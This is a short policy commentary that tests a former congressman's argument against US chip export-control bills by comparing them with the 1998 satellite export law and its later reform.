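In November 2026 Todd Tiahrt, the former congressman who regrets voting for the 1998 law, cited that law in Townhall to argue against the chip bills then before Congress. He argues that controls give foreign customers a reason to stop buying American technology, and that controls written into law are hard to undo. Reforming the satellite rules took nearly 15 years because the president could not change them without Congress.

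He is right about the statute. A mistake in the chip bills would be harder to correct than one in an ordinary Commerce Department rule, but the bills' sponsors want that rigidity because they distrust the president's trade deals.

The comparison is weaker on lost customers. The satellite law burdened sales to allies, which gave European manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts and a market for satellites built without them. The chip bills mainly target China. Biden's cancelled Diffusion Rule, which required licences for chips worldwide, was closer to the satellite law. The MATCH Act is also closer, because it would pressure allied makers of chip equipment, who might respond by removing American components from their designs.

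Even the European threat was smaller than Tiahrt suggests. By 2013 the main seller of ITAR-free satellites had stopped selling them, and investigators found that its most profitable model had always contained controlled American parts. Huawei may be a more serious competitor, because it has a huge home market and the Chinese government is determined to replace American chips. But when Congress corrected the satellite law, it freed sales to allies and kept the embargo on China, so the reform Tiahrt praises preserved the kind of restriction he now opposes.
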